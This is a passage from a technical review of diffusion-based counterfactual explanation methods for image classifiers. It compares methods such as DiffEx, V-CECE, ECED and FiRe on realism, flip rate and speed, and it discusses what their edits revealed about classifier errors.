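Restricting the gradient to 20 channels lowers the flip rate by 7 to 14 percentage points and barely improves the FID. The flip rates are on par with LDCE only against the harder WordNet targets, although Motzkus and colleagues describe them as on par overall. For VGG16 and ResNet-18, the total pixel change is about 12 per cent larger, even though they describe the new counterfactuals as closer to the originals. The change is probably larger because they reduced the weight of the distance term so that it would not undo the new features.

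Restricting the number of channels gives control over the edit. With only ten channels, the flip rate still exceeds 75 per cent. In an edit from a water ouzel to a red-backed sandpiper, changing a small number of channels altered details of the bird, while LDCE turned the upper part of the original bird into a new, upside-down one.

To check that the edits target the selected concepts, Motzkus and colleagues measured how much each channel's contribution to the classifier's answer changed. The contributions of the selected channels changed clearly more than those of randomly chosen ones. This confirms that the restriction works inside the classifier, but not that the visible change in the image causes these shifts. CoLa-DCE filters the gradient at one layer without limiting which pixel patterns can activate the channels there, so an adversarial perturbation could pass the same test.

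CoLa-DCE adds to this doubt by lifting the restriction for the last 50 steps, about a quarter of the total at LDCE's settings. Motzkus and colleagues report that this raises the flip rate without visibly changing the content. They attribute the gain to refined edges, but an adversarial perturbation would have the same effect. Some flips may therefore not depend on the displayed concepts at all. Reporting the flip rate with the restriction kept until the end would show how many.

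A 2025 workshop paper by Motzkus and Schmid, *Concepts Guide and Explain Diffusion Visual Counterfactuals*, repeats these results. It also marks each concept's influence as positive or negative, which is useful because the selection ignores signs. Like the LDCE paper, it warns of poor results on images unlike the generator's training data.

### Starting from a list of words

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) introduces DiffEx, which starts with named attributes and then looks for their effects on the classifier. The language model GPT-4 uses a few images from the domain, a task description and examples of the desired output to produce a hierarchy of attributes, such as "beak", then "beak colour", then "yellow". The editing tool Ledits++ then uses Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the models described so far, to apply each attribute to a set of photographs.

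Let $T(x_i,s)$ be photograph $x_i$ after the edit for attribute $s$, and $f_y$ the classifier's score for class $y$. The influence of the attribute is the change in the average score over $N$ photographs:

$$I(s)=\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f_y\big(T(x_i,s)\big)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f_y(x_i)\Big|$$

DiffEx requires only the classifier's scores, not its gradient. It ranks features for a whole set of images instead of looking for the smallest edit that changes one decision, because an attribute can have a large influence on the scores without changing the decision for any image.

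DiffEx uses a beam search because testing every attribute and combination would take too long. It scores the broad groups first, keeps the best few above a threshold, and then tests their subtypes. It keeps a subtype only if it influences the classifier more than its parent group does. For an age classifier, the search found that a Balbo beard, a short style without sideburns, made people seem older than a full beard did. It also found that changing the lip colour or the eye make-up alone hardly affected the score, but changing both made the person seem much younger to the classifier.

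The search can also miss features. If a broad group scores poorly, DiffEx never tests its subtypes. An attribute that raises the score by 0.3 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half has an influence of zero. The 2024 version of the paper defined influence as the average of the absolute changes, which would give 0.3, but the version published in 2025 uses the formula above.

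Kazimi and colleagues list the ten strongest attributes for four of their classifiers. The table shows the first three and the last of each ten:

| Classifier | Strongest attributes | Tenth attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Age | eyebrows 0.74, make-up 0.50, moustache 0.47 | hair 0.10 |
| Bird species | upperparts colour 0.55, head colour 0.55, beak shape 0.38 | feather texture 0.04 |
| Leaf health | base colour 0.97, vein colour 0.91, tip colour 0.89 | orientation 0.03 |
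| Retinal disease | glaucoma 0.43, subretinal haemorrhage 0.42, intraretinal haemorrhage 0.35 | cataract 0.04 |

Some of these names explain very little because they are diagnoses, such as "glaucoma" and "leaf disease", which scored 0.77 for leaf health. If Stable Diffusion XL draws whatever it associates with "glaucoma" and the disease score changes, a doctor still doesn't know which visible feature the classifier used.

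The results are more informative for everyday scenes. Kazimi and colleagues found that a collar makes the classifier more likely to label a pet as a dog, and they suspect that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training data. Removing caviar from a plate shifted the prediction from fine dining towards fast food, and adding a tractor to a scene shifted it towards rural. An earlier method, StylEx, needs a new GAN for each classifier and a person to name every feature it finds. It also handles only simple subjects, such as a cropped face or a single leaf.

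In a user study, 35 participants saw an edited picture of a bird and chose which of four attributes best explained the edit. They were right 88.4 per cent of the time with DiffEx, 76.5 per cent with StylEx and 53 per cent with a Grad-CAM heat map. But DiffEx displayed the name of the attribute next to the picture, so the study hardly tests whether the edit itself was clear.

A retraining experiment provides better evidence that the edits capture something useful. When Kazimi and colleagues retrained an age classifier with 100 edited faces added to its training data, its accuracy on people with bangs rose from 68 to 96 per cent. But ordinary photographs of people with bangs might have helped just as much.

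### Does the edit change only what its name says?

If an edit meant for the eyebrows also smooths the skin, DiffEx's score for the eyebrows includes the effect of both changes. In a second user study, 50 participants rated how well the edits left everything else unchanged, and the average was 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects can distort DiffEx's scores and consider them a particular concern in medical imaging.

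Oueslati and colleagues build the named concepts into the generator. Their method, C-VCE, inserts a small network into the middle of the denoiser. This network predicts from the noisy latent whether the face has attributes such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the denoiser uses these predictions. To create a counterfactual, the user overrides one of them, for instance by setting "smiling" to 1. Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the effect of this change. A mask computed from a classifier's gradient determines where the edit may take place, and C-VCE pulls the latent back towards the original outside the mask.

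C-VCE takes only its autoencoder from Stable Diffusion. Oueslati and colleagues trained the denoiser on CelebA and its attribute labels, so the generator is specific to that dataset and its vocabulary is fixed. They compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works on latents. For smiles, C-VCE changed the pixels 31 per cent less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4 per cent of its images, compared with 3.8 per cent for DVCE. C-VCE's flip rate was slightly lower, at 97.9 per cent compared with 99.8 per cent.

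The attributes are not independent, however. When the researchers tried to add beards to women, C-VCE flipped the classifier's decision in only 1.3 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the DVCE variant. They see the low rate as an advantage, because bearded women are rare in CelebA and the DVCE edits looked pasted on. But someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on beards or on gender needs images of bearded women. Changing "male" also removed make-up but left long hair in place, in line with the correlations in CelebA. Changing one named attribute can thus change several visible features, and the viewer again has to guess which one affected the classifier.

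V-CECE avoids some of this by editing one object at a time. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, take their concepts from human annotations that list the objects in each image. Their method finds the image of the target class with the most similar list, then computes the cheapest set of edits $E$ that turns one list into the other:

$$\min_E\;\sum_{a\to b}d(a,b)+\sum_{a\ \text{removed}}d(a,\text{root})+\sum_{b\ \text{added}}d(b,\text{root})$$

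Here $d$ is the distance between two words in WordNet, and the root is the most general word. Replacing a car with a truck is therefore a small edit, while removing the car is an edit whose size is the distance from "car" to the root. An inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which repaints only a marked area, makes the edits one by one until the classifier's prediction changes. No part of the system needs training or access to the classifier's gradient.

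Applying all the edits makes the image's list of objects match that of another image, which the classifier already assigns to the target class. Spanos and colleagues argue that this guarantees a flip, but the classifier receives a repainted photograph that may differ from the other image in any respect the annotations leave out. On driving scenes, the flip rate for DenseNet, a convolutional network, was only 85 to 89 per cent.

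Volunteers looked at the intermediate images in each sequence of edits to a driving scene and marked the point where the answer should change between "stop" and "move". They also judged whether the final image was free of visible errors.

| Classifier | Edits until it flipped | Edits until people expected a flip | Images without visible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.2 | 2.2 | 60% |
| EfficientNet | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30% |
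| Swin Transformer | 6.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81% |

In one scene, a car blocks the road. Removing the car was enough to change the classifications given by the volunteers and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general vision-language model from 2024 that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. DenseNet's classification changed only after six edits, by which time a building and some pavement had disappeared and a halo had appeared.

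Spanos and colleagues conclude that Claude models use concepts much as people do, while the conventional networks do not. The late flips do give reason not to treat the last edit as the explanation, since the network may have responded to the accumulated damage. But the broader conclusion depends heavily on the driving data. On everyday indoor and outdoor scenes from the Visual Genome dataset, the convolutional network ResNet-18 flipped after about 2.5 edits and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 2.7 to 3.0. The set-up may also favour the Claude models, because their prompt told them to attend to the meaning of each class and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided where new objects should go. The researchers describe their survey as small and its results as early.

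### A feature without a ready name

Concepts drawn from a classifier's channels come from the model under study, but they need interpretation, and a single feature may be spread over many channels. Concepts from a language model or from annotations are easy to read, but the list may omit features the classifier uses, and the ranking would not show the omission.

The attributes that Kazimi and colleagues list for DiffEx and StylEx suggest that this happens. DiffEx has more entries overall, but StylEx, which uses the classifier to learn its features, found the black tear marks of wildcats and the halos around spots on leaves, neither of which is in DiffEx's top ten. This is only weak evidence, because the two methods may not have explained identical classifiers.

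A list of words can mislead even when it contains relevant terms. Suppose a classifier tells two dog breeds apart by dividing the distance between the eyes by the length of the muzzle. It outputs "breed A" if the ratio is above 0.5 and "breed B" otherwise. No everyday word describes this ratio, and a language model would be more likely to suggest "long muzzle" and "wide-set eyes".

| Edit | Eye distance | Muzzle length | Ratio | Answer |
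|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 cm | 10 cm | 0.60 | A |
| Longer muzzle | 6 cm | 13 cm | 0.46 | B |
| Wider-set eyes | 8 cm | 10 cm | 0.80 | A |
| Both | 8 cm | 13 cm | 0.62 | A |

If the score equals the ratio, the longer muzzle has an influence of 0.14 and the wider-set eyes have an influence of 0.20. DiffEx would report both as separate features. The combined edit, which shows that only the proportion matters, has an influence of 0.02. DiffEx's search would discard it, because it keeps a combination only if its influence exceeds that of the attribute it started from. V-CECE could not describe the proportion, since its list for the photograph would contain only "dog".

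CoLa-DCE could select a channel that responds to a low ratio of eye spacing to muzzle length without needing a word for it. The edited image might show a longer muzzle, and a viewer might label the change "long muzzle". But the channel's reference images should also include dogs with short muzzles and very close-set eyes, which don't fit that label. A viewer who notices them can revise the label and check it with a text-guided edit that changes eye spacing and muzzle length in proportion, which should leave the score almost unchanged.

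## Do general generators match dataset-specific ones?

A pretrained text-to-image model saves users from training a generator for each dataset, but this is of little use if the explanations are much worse. Most published comparisons use two datasets, the CelebA HQ portraits and the ImageNet photographs. In scores from 2023 and 2024, the general generators come close to the dataset-specific ones, and which does better often depends on the measures used. By 2026, the best dataset-specific methods are clearly ahead on portraits, at least in realism. However, much of their lead comes from limiting where and how long they edit, which a general generator could in principle do too.

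### Portraits

The CelebA HQ comparison covers two tasks, changing a smile and changing apparent age, with the same DenseNet-121 as the target classifier. DiME and ACE use diffusion models trained on CelebA HQ. TIME and LDCE-txt use versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without fine-tuning them on faces, although TIME learns its new words from the dataset.

ACE has two versions, one that measures distance to the original by absolute differences (ℓ1) and one that uses Euclidean distance (ℓ2). The table lists each with and without post-processing, a second pass that pastes the changed regions into the original photograph. Each cell gives the score for smiles, then the score for age. Lower is better for FID, sFID, MNAC and CD, and higher is better for COUT and the flip rate.

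| Method | FID | sFID | Face similarity | MNAC | CD | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1, 18.7 | 27.7, 27.8 | 0.67, 0.66 | 2.63, 2.10 | 1.82, 4.29 | 0.65, 0.56 | 97.0%, 97.0% |
| ACE ℓ1, without post-processing | 26.1, 24.6 | 36.8, 38.0 | 0.80, 0.77 | 2.33, 1.95 | 2.49, 4.61 | 0.47, 0.46 | 95.7%, 98.7% |
| ACE ℓ1, with post-processing | 3.2, 5.3 | 20.2, 21.7 | 0.89, 0.81 | 1.56, 1.53 | 2.61, 5.40 | 0.55, 0.40 | 95.0%, 95.0% |
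| ACE ℓ2, without post-processing | 26.0, 24.2 | 35.2, 34.9 | 0.80, 0.77 | 2.39, 2.02 | 2.40, 4.29 | 0.50, 0.53 | 97.9%, 99.7% |
| ACE ℓ2, with post-processing | 6.9, 16.4 | 22.0, 28.2 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.87, 1.92 | 2.21, 4.21 | 0.59, 0.53 | 95.0%, 95.0% |
| TIME | 11.0, 20.9 | 23.8, 32.9 | 0.79, 0.63 | 2.97, 4.19 | 2.32, 4.29 | 0.63, 0.31 | 97.1%, 89.9% |
| LDCE-txt | 13.3, 13.9 | 25.5, 25.3 | 0.76, 0.71 | 2.57, 2.38 | 2.01, 3.99 | 0.61, 0.58 | 93.0%, 98.2% |

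ACE's lead in realism comes from the pasting. With the same generator and the same attack, post-processing lowers the ℓ1 version's FID for smiles from 26.1 to 3.2. Without it, both general-purpose methods produce more realistic portraits than ACE on both tasks. Even sFID improves with the pasting, since most pixels in the resulting image still come from a real photograph. Schrodi and colleagues put an asterisk on the ACE results with post-processing, while Jeanneret and colleagues put it on the results without.

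The two Stable Diffusion methods, TIME and LDCE-txt, differ greatly on age. TIME changes about four other attributes per face, compared with about two for every other method, and has the lowest flip rate in the table. A face-recognition network matched only 79.3 per cent of TIME's age edits to the original person, against at least 95 per cent for DiME and ACE. LDCE-txt does much better with nearly the same generator, so TIME's weakness probably comes from its learned words or its editing method, not from Stable Diffusion's ability to generate faces.

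The methods also make different numbers of attempts to flip each image. TIME makes up to four, and its flip rate of 89.9 per cent for age includes these retries. DiME also retries after a failure, but LDCE runs once with fixed settings. If LDCE's failures were independent, a second run from different noise would raise its flip rate for smiles from 93 to 99.5 per cent, although some photographs are probably harder to flip on every run. Jeanneret and colleagues also compute FID only on the images whose class flipped, so failed edits do not worsen a method's realism score.

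### ImageNet

Schrodi and colleagues also included DVCE and SVCE in the broad ImageNet test they used for their ablation. SVCE, an earlier method from DVCE's developers, changes pixels directly, within a fixed limit, using the gradient of an adversarially robust classifier. Besides the usual scores, Schrodi and colleagues measured the distance between the original and edited images in an autoencoder's latent space, because ordinary pixel distance is sensitive to fine detail that hardly matters to a viewer.

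| Method | Parts trained on ImageNet | FID | sFID | Latent distance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVCE | Robust classifier | 22.4 | 28.4 | 27 | 83.8% |
| DVCE | Diffusion model and robust classifier | 15.1 | 21.1 | 38 | 99.6% |
| LDCE-cls | Latent diffusion model | 14.0 | 19.3 | 36 | 83.1% |
| LDCE-txt | None | 21.0 | 26.5 | 31 | 84.4% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, because both methods use the same guidance and differ mainly in the generator. The ImageNet generator improves FID and sFID by about seven points each. The flip rates are almost equal, and LDCE-txt stays closer to the original image. Schrodi and colleagues also judge the LDCE-cls images higher in quality. Some of the difference may come from the settings, which they tuned separately for each version, but a generator trained on the matching dataset seems to produce more realistic edits.

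SVCE has the best average rank across seven measures, 2.71, followed by LDCE-cls with 3.07, but an overall ranking can reveal little about the quality of explanations. SVCE's small edits give it the lowest distances and the best precision and recall. However, Schrodi and colleagues found artefacts in its images that looked like copied and pasted patches. More importantly, SVCE generates its edits from the robust classifier alone, without using the target classifier. DVCE's scores need similar caution because its robust classifier largely determines what its images show.

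DVCE's scores also changed between the two versions of the LDCE paper, while LDCE's own scores in this test did not. In 2023, Schrodi and colleagues reported a flip rate of 84.0 per cent and an FID of 23.9 for DVCE, so LDCE-txt appeared more realistic at about the same flip rate. In the revision, DVCE has a flip rate of 99.6 per cent and an FID of 15.1, which puts this dataset-specific generator well ahead of LDCE-txt, the general one, on both measures. The reversal probably came from settings that allow larger edits, since DVCE's pixel distance rose from 24 to 38. Schrodi and colleagues state in the revision that they followed the evaluation protocol of DVCE's developers.

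### Should a counterfactual resemble the original more or less?

ACE takes so much computation that Schrodi and colleagues compared it with LDCE on only three pairs of classes. The result depends on whether a higher or lower S3, the similarity between the original and edited images, counts as better. The ACE and TIME papers count higher as better because a counterfactual should stay close to the original, while the revised LDCE paper counts lower as better. The table shows the average rank for edits between zebras and sorrel horses, recalculated in the last column with higher S3 as better.

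| Method | FID | sFID | S3 | COUT | Flip rate | Rank, lower S3 better | Rank, higher S3 better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE ℓ1 | 84.5 | 122.7 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 47% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| ACE ℓ2 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 81% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| LDCE-cls | 93.6 | 113.8 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 88% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| LDCE-txt | 98.1 | 121.7 | 0.71 | −0.21 | 81% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Reversing S3 moves ACE ℓ2 ahead of LDCE-cls for one of the three class pairs. LDCE-cls stays first for the other two, which are cheetahs with cougars and one cat breed with another. LDCE-txt, the only method with a general generator, drops to last place for all three pairs.

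Schrodi and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a lower S3. Across the 12 results in this test, S3 and the flip rate have a rank correlation of −0.83, so methods with a lower S3 tend to flip more images. They also argue that SimSiam's features respond to meaningful content, so a lower similarity means the method changed something a person would notice. The ACE ℓ1 result supports their concern about high S3, which a method can achieve by changing almost nothing. Its S3 of 0.92 looks excellent, but it flipped fewer than half of the images.

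However, this correlation would be expected if closeness and validity conflict, so it doesn't justify dropping closeness as a goal. The flip rate already rewards valid edits, so also counting a low S3 as a success rewards large edits twice. The revised paper is also inconsistent, because its broad ImageNet test counts a smaller latent distance as better.

Comparing S3 between methods with similar flip rates would be fairer. ACE ℓ2 and LDCE-txt both flipped 81 per cent of the zebras and horses. ACE ℓ2 had a much higher S3 and better FID and sFID, while LDCE-txt had a slightly better COUT. ACE ℓ2 therefore has the stronger result on this pair of classes, although Schrodi and colleagues consider its edits so slight that the important features are hard to see.

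The ranking on portraits also depends on whether lower or higher similarity counts as better. The revised LDCE paper again counts lower as better, because face similarity tends to be lower where COUT is higher (rank correlation −0.5). By this rule, LDCE-txt has an average rank of 3.50, almost level with DiME's 3.46, and Schrodi and colleagues describe it as competitive. If higher similarity is better, ACE ℓ1 with post-processing leads with an average rank of 3.21, and LDCE-txt's worsens to 3.79. Preferring lower similarity is especially hard to defend for faces, since an explanation of why a classifier considers someone old should still show the same person.

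### Seconds per explanation

The timings come from tests on different hardware, so they are comparable only within each test. Schrodi and colleagues measured throughput on an Nvidia RTX 3090, with as many images per batch as its 24 gigabytes of memory allowed. LDCE-txt took 156 seconds for four counterfactuals (39 seconds each), DVCE took 210 seconds for four (about 53 seconds each), and ACE took 184 seconds for one.

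The earlier figures of 45 seconds for TIME, 62 for ACE and 163 for DiME come from the cluster of Jeanneret and colleagues. They report using an Nvidia GTX 1080 for TIME, a much older card than the RTX 3090. ACE nevertheless appears three times as fast in their test as in the other, so combining the two sets of figures would be misleading.

TIME's 45 seconds is for one edit with 35 inversion steps and apparently excludes the time spent on earlier failed attempts. For smiles, a photograph that needs all four attempts goes through 25, 30, 35 and 35 inversion steps, which would take about 160 seconds at the same speed. In Jeanneret and colleagues' ablation, 30 per cent of smile edits succeeded at the first setting and 74 per cent at the second. If every photograph whose classification flips at one setting also flips at all stronger ones, the average time per photograph, including failed attempts,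 is roughly 74 seconds, which is longer than their figure for ACE.

### ECED: a general generator with a mask

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduced ECED, which combines a mask with a small version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Score-CAM, a saliency method, marks the region that matters most for the original class. ECED then adjusts the decoder and the latent over 500 optimisation steps so that everything outside the region looks as it did in the photograph.

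To make the edit, the generator adds a little noise and removes it in 5 of the usual 50 steps, guided by a prompt for the target class. The classifier evaluates the result, and ECED backpropagates the classification loss to the starting latent. ECED then sets the gradient to zero outside the region, updates the latent, and repeats the process.

Luu and colleagues prove that this deletion does not turn the gradient against the target class. Let $u$ be the complete gradient and $v$ the part that remains. Since $v$ equals $u$ inside the region and zero elsewhere, $u\cdot v=\lVert v\rVert^2$, and the angle between them satisfies

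$$\cos\angle(u,v)=\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

The angle is below 90 degrees unless the gradient is zero throughout the region, so a small enough step against $v$ still lowers the loss. Shrinking the region generally increases the angle and slows progress. When Luu and colleagues raised the threshold for including a pixel from 0.5 to 0.7, the flip rate on 100 images fell from 100 to 95 per cent, while COUT rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

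The next table compares their results for ResNet-50 with those of two other methods on the same class pairs. Each cell gives sFID, S3 and the flip rate.

| Class pair | ACE ℓ2 | LDCE-txt | ECED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 98.4, 0.90, 81% | 121.7, 0.71, 81% | 97.8, 0.86, 98.5% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 102.5, 0.88, 95% | 110.8, 0.59, 98% | 76.6, 0.96, 100% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 160.4, 0.78, 97% | 161.5, 0.61, 99% | 71.2, 0.94, 100% |

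These results suggest that a general generator can compete on ImageNet if the method protects the rest of the photograph. The comparison is not exact, since ECED worked at 512 by 512 pixels and LDCE at 256 by 256. Some edits may also contain adversarial perturbations, because five denoising steps may not remove all the invisible patterns that gradient search on a latent can produce. High similarity and high COUT could result from precise edits or from flips that depend partly on invisible changes. Luu and colleagues checked several counterfactuals with Score-CAM and found that the highlighted regions matched the visible changes, but the sample was small.

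Luu and colleagues fine-tuned ECED's generator on the task for CelebA HQ, so the result doesn't show what a general generator can do unaided. ECED's sFID was 24.9 for smiles and 31.6 for age, no better overall than LDCE-txt's. Its Correlation Difference for smiles was 5.08, about twice that of the other methods, but ECED was used to explain a VGG-16 classifier, while the others were used to explain DenseNet-121.

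ECED is also slow, at about 150 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100. Luu and colleagues list 184 seconds for ACE and 52 for DVCE, but these times probably come from the earlier RTX 3090 test, whose figures they closely match. The A100 is faster than the RTX 3090, so ECED may be slower relative to ACE and DVCE than these times show.

### FiRe: a dataset-specific generator that needs half a second

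*FiRe*, from August 2026, instead trains a new generator for each dataset, without text or class labels. The generator, Pixel Mean Flow, predicts a clean image from a noisy one in a single step. FiRe mixes the photograph with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40 and keeps the noise at this level while it edits. In each of up to 15 rounds, the classifier evaluates the current clean image, FiRe uses the classifier's gradient to change the noisy version, and the generator predicts the next clean image.

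The size of each change after the first round depends on how far the process has gone and how close the image is to the target class:

$$\eta_k=\eta\,\frac{k}{K-1}\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{P-p_k}{P}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the round number, starting from 0, $K$ is the maximum number of rounds, $p_k$ is the classifier's probability for the target class, and $P$ is the probability at which FiRe stops. With the standard settings of $\eta=0.02$, $K=15$ and $P=0.85$, an image that has reached a probability of 0.425 by $k=7$ gets a step size of 0.005, a quarter of the base value. More than 99 per cent of successful edits finish within ten rounds.

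FiRe also uses two masks based on the classifier's gradient. One covers every region selected so far, so that an edit can keep developing in the noisy version. The other covers only the current region and determines which changes appear in the clean image. Everything else comes from the original photograph.

On CelebA HQ, FiRe reached an FID of 1.98 for smiles and 3.02 for age, with sFID scores of 17.9 and 18.6 and a flip rate of 99.9 per cent on both tasks. It did slightly better than MaskDiME, the strongest recent competitor in its comparison, and far better than LDCE-txt or TIME. On chest X-rays, the task was to remove pacemakers that the classifier used as a shortcut. FiRe flipped the classifier's prediction for every image, with an FID of 17.4 compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME.

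FiRe's ablation on smiles shows how much of this success depends on the generator. Each row adds one component:

| Version | FID | sFID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise level, no masks | 19.1 | 30.2 | 95.2% |
| With FiRe's masks | 4.0 | 24.3 | 99.9% |
| With adaptive step size | 3.5 | 22.9 | 99.9% |
| With early stopping | 2.0 | 17.9 | 99.9% |

Without masks, this modern generator trained on faces produces less realistic results than TIME or LDCE-txt. With masks, its FID is far better, but its sFID is about the same as theirs. Only limiting the size and number of changes makes it clearly better on both metrics. The comparison uses results from different papers, so it can't separate the effects exactly, but it is consistent with the effect of post-processing on ACE.

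General-purpose methods also remain competitive on some measures. FiRe changes about half as many other attributes as LDCE-txt, but LDCE-txt has the better Correlation Difference on both tasks. FiRe's comparison, like CLEAR's, uses LDCE's lower COUT scores from 2023. LDCE's revised scores are close to FiRe's 0.62 for smiles and 0.55 for age. FiRe's developers attribute its modest COUT to early stopping, since the method returns an image as soon as the classifier is confident enough.

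The FiRe paper argues against treating LDCE and TIME as direct competitors because they rely on conditioning or supervision beyond the target classifier, though it includes both in its CelebA HQ results. The objection is reasonable to the extent that a prompt supplies information about the target class that the classifier did not provide. But FiRe also has an advantage, because its generator is trained on the same kind of images the classifier handles. Excluding text-guided methods would make the comparison more uniform, but it would not help someone who has a classifier and no suitable images for training a generator.

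For users who do have the images, a general generator now has less of a practical advantage. FiRe generated 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each, though for smaller 128 by 128 pixel portraits. Training its CelebA HQ generator took 12 hours on four AMD MI250X graphics cards, compared with the days of training that Jeanneret and colleagues estimated for DiME and ACE. In the same 48 card-hours, LDCE-txt could produce about 4,400 explanations at 39 seconds each. Ignoring the differences between the cards, training therefore saves computing time after a few thousand images. Someone who wants to examine a hundred misclassified photographs would still save time with a pretrained model.

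### Still mostly Stable Diffusion 1.x

The general-purpose methods in these comparisons use old generators. LDCE, TIME and DiG-IN use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a version of it, and V-CECE and ECED, both from 2025, use variants of 1.5. DiffEx uses the newer Stable Diffusion XL, but it doesn't look for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's prediction. CLEAR and FiRe use newer generation techniques, but with models trained on the specific dataset.

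The published scores therefore compare the newest dataset-specific generators with general ones that are several years older. Schrodi and colleagues expect LDCE to benefit from better pretrained models, and its algorithm would allow replacing the current one. Running the same guidance and mask with three generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, a current text-to-image model and a dataset-specific generator) would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the general model's age and how much from its training images.

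## What have these counterfactuals revealed about classifiers?

To learn something true about a classifier from counterfactuals, someone has to look at the edited images, form a hypothesis about the features the classifier uses, and test it on other images. Flip rates and FID scores can't replace these steps. LDCE and DiG-IN have both led to such tests, though some are much stronger than others.

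### Young eagles, painted spoons and closed-toe sandals

Schrodi and colleagues used LDCE to examine photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had misclassified. They edited each photograph toward its correct class to show what would have let the classifier recognise the object. The classifier took one young bald eagle for a kite, another bird of prey. The edit suggested that it did so because the eagle lacked the white head and tail that bald eagles develop only as they age. The researchers suspected that most of ImageNet's bald eagles are adults. Two other edits suggested that the classifier mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes.

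To test these ideas, they collected 50 photographs of each kind from the internet and measured how often the classifier misclassified them. They then added 25 of each kind to the ImageNet training set, retrained only the classifier's last layer, and tested it on the other 25.

| Photographs | Suspected confusion | Error rate before retraining | Reduction on the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young bald eagles | Kite | 88% | 40% |
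| Painted wooden spoons | Maraca | 74% | 32% |
| Closed-toe sandals | Running shoe | 48% | 16% |

Accuracy on ImageNet as a whole rose by only about 0.2 per cent. The reductions are probably percentage points, since they would then correspond to exactly 10, 8 and 4 of the 25 test images. Four images is very little evidence, because if each changed answer were equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the eagle and spoon results.

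The high error rates confirm that the classifier has trouble with young eagles, but not that the missing white head is the reason. The researchers chose photographs that showed the suspected feature, and young eagles also differ from adults in their plumage and beak. The researchers also give no error rates for adult eagles, plain spoons or open sandals. This matters most for the sandals, because the classifier got about half of the collected sandal photographs right and may do little better on ordinary ones. A more direct test would be to whiten the heads of the young eagles, leave the rest of each photograph unchanged, and see whether the predicted class changes.

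Retraining doesn't identify the cause either, since 25 extra photographs of young eagles should help no matter which feature the classifier was missing. But because only the last layer changed, the improvement shows that the earlier layers already extracted information that could separate at least some young eagles from other birds, and that the last layer had not learned to use it.

The eagle study is still a good example of how a counterfactual can be useful. The counterfactual for one misclassified photograph led to a group of likely errors and an easy way to reduce them. But an attentive person might have noticed the same pattern by looking through the misclassified eagles, and the study did not compare the two approaches.

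### Glasses and apparent age

Schrodi and colleagues also applied LDCE to a DenseNet-121 that classifies the CelebA HQ portraits as young or old. In their examples, glasses appeared when LDCE made a face old and disappeared when it made a face young. Glasses are a spurious feature because they correlate with a class in the training data but do not define it. The correlation was already known, but it was an open question whether this classifier relied on it.

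The researchers checked this with InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions. They added glasses to images of 50 young people and removed them from images of 50 old people, then calculated the average change in the classifier's output, much as DiffEx does to rank attributes. Adding glasses moved the output 7.6 per cent towards "old", and removing them moved it 8.7 per cent towards "young".

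This is a better test than the one with the eagles, because it compares each face with itself. But its editor, InstructPix2Pix, is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, so it may share LDCE's association between glasses and age. As with DiffEx, the measured effect would then include any wrinkles that the editor added along with the glasses. The opposite shifts in the two groups make a general side effect of editing, such as a blur that makes everyone look older, an unlikely explanation, but a shared association would also produce opposite shifts.

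Pasting the same pair of glasses onto every face would avoid this problem, since no other pixels would change. An easier control would be to use a separate attribute classifier to measure which other attributes InstructPix2Pix changed.

The size of the effect is also hard to judge. The classifier converts a raw score into a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Moving the output from 0.50 to 0.576 takes a change of about 0.3 in the raw score, but moving it from 0.02 to 0.096 takes about 1.65. The same average shift could therefore reflect a weak influence on borderline faces or a strong one on faces that scored near 0 or 1. Schrodi and colleagues do not report how often the glasses alone changed the predicted class.

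### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Both LDCE studies began with existing photographs. DiG-IN can also generate images from scratch to look for errors that nobody suspected. Augustin and colleagues did this by choosing a class $y$ and optimising the generator's inputs $u$ until one classifier was confident of the class and another was not:

$$\max_u\;p_f\big(y\mid D(z_0(u))\big)-p_g\big(y\mid D(z_0(u))\big)$$

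The search starts from an image generated with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, so the result is not a counterfactual of a given photograph. It still comes from the same optimisation and leads to the same kind of hypothesis.

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. It can classify images without training on a fixed set of classes by picking the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification. Augustin and colleagues searched for images on which zero-shot CLIP disagreed with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In the errors they found, CLIP responded to parts of the class name instead of the object the whole name describes.

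To check that the errors also occur with real images, they searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, for the same subjects. The table gives both classifiers' confidence in the wrong class for the two real images they show in each case:

| Class CLIP predicted | What the images showed | CLIP | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.02 |
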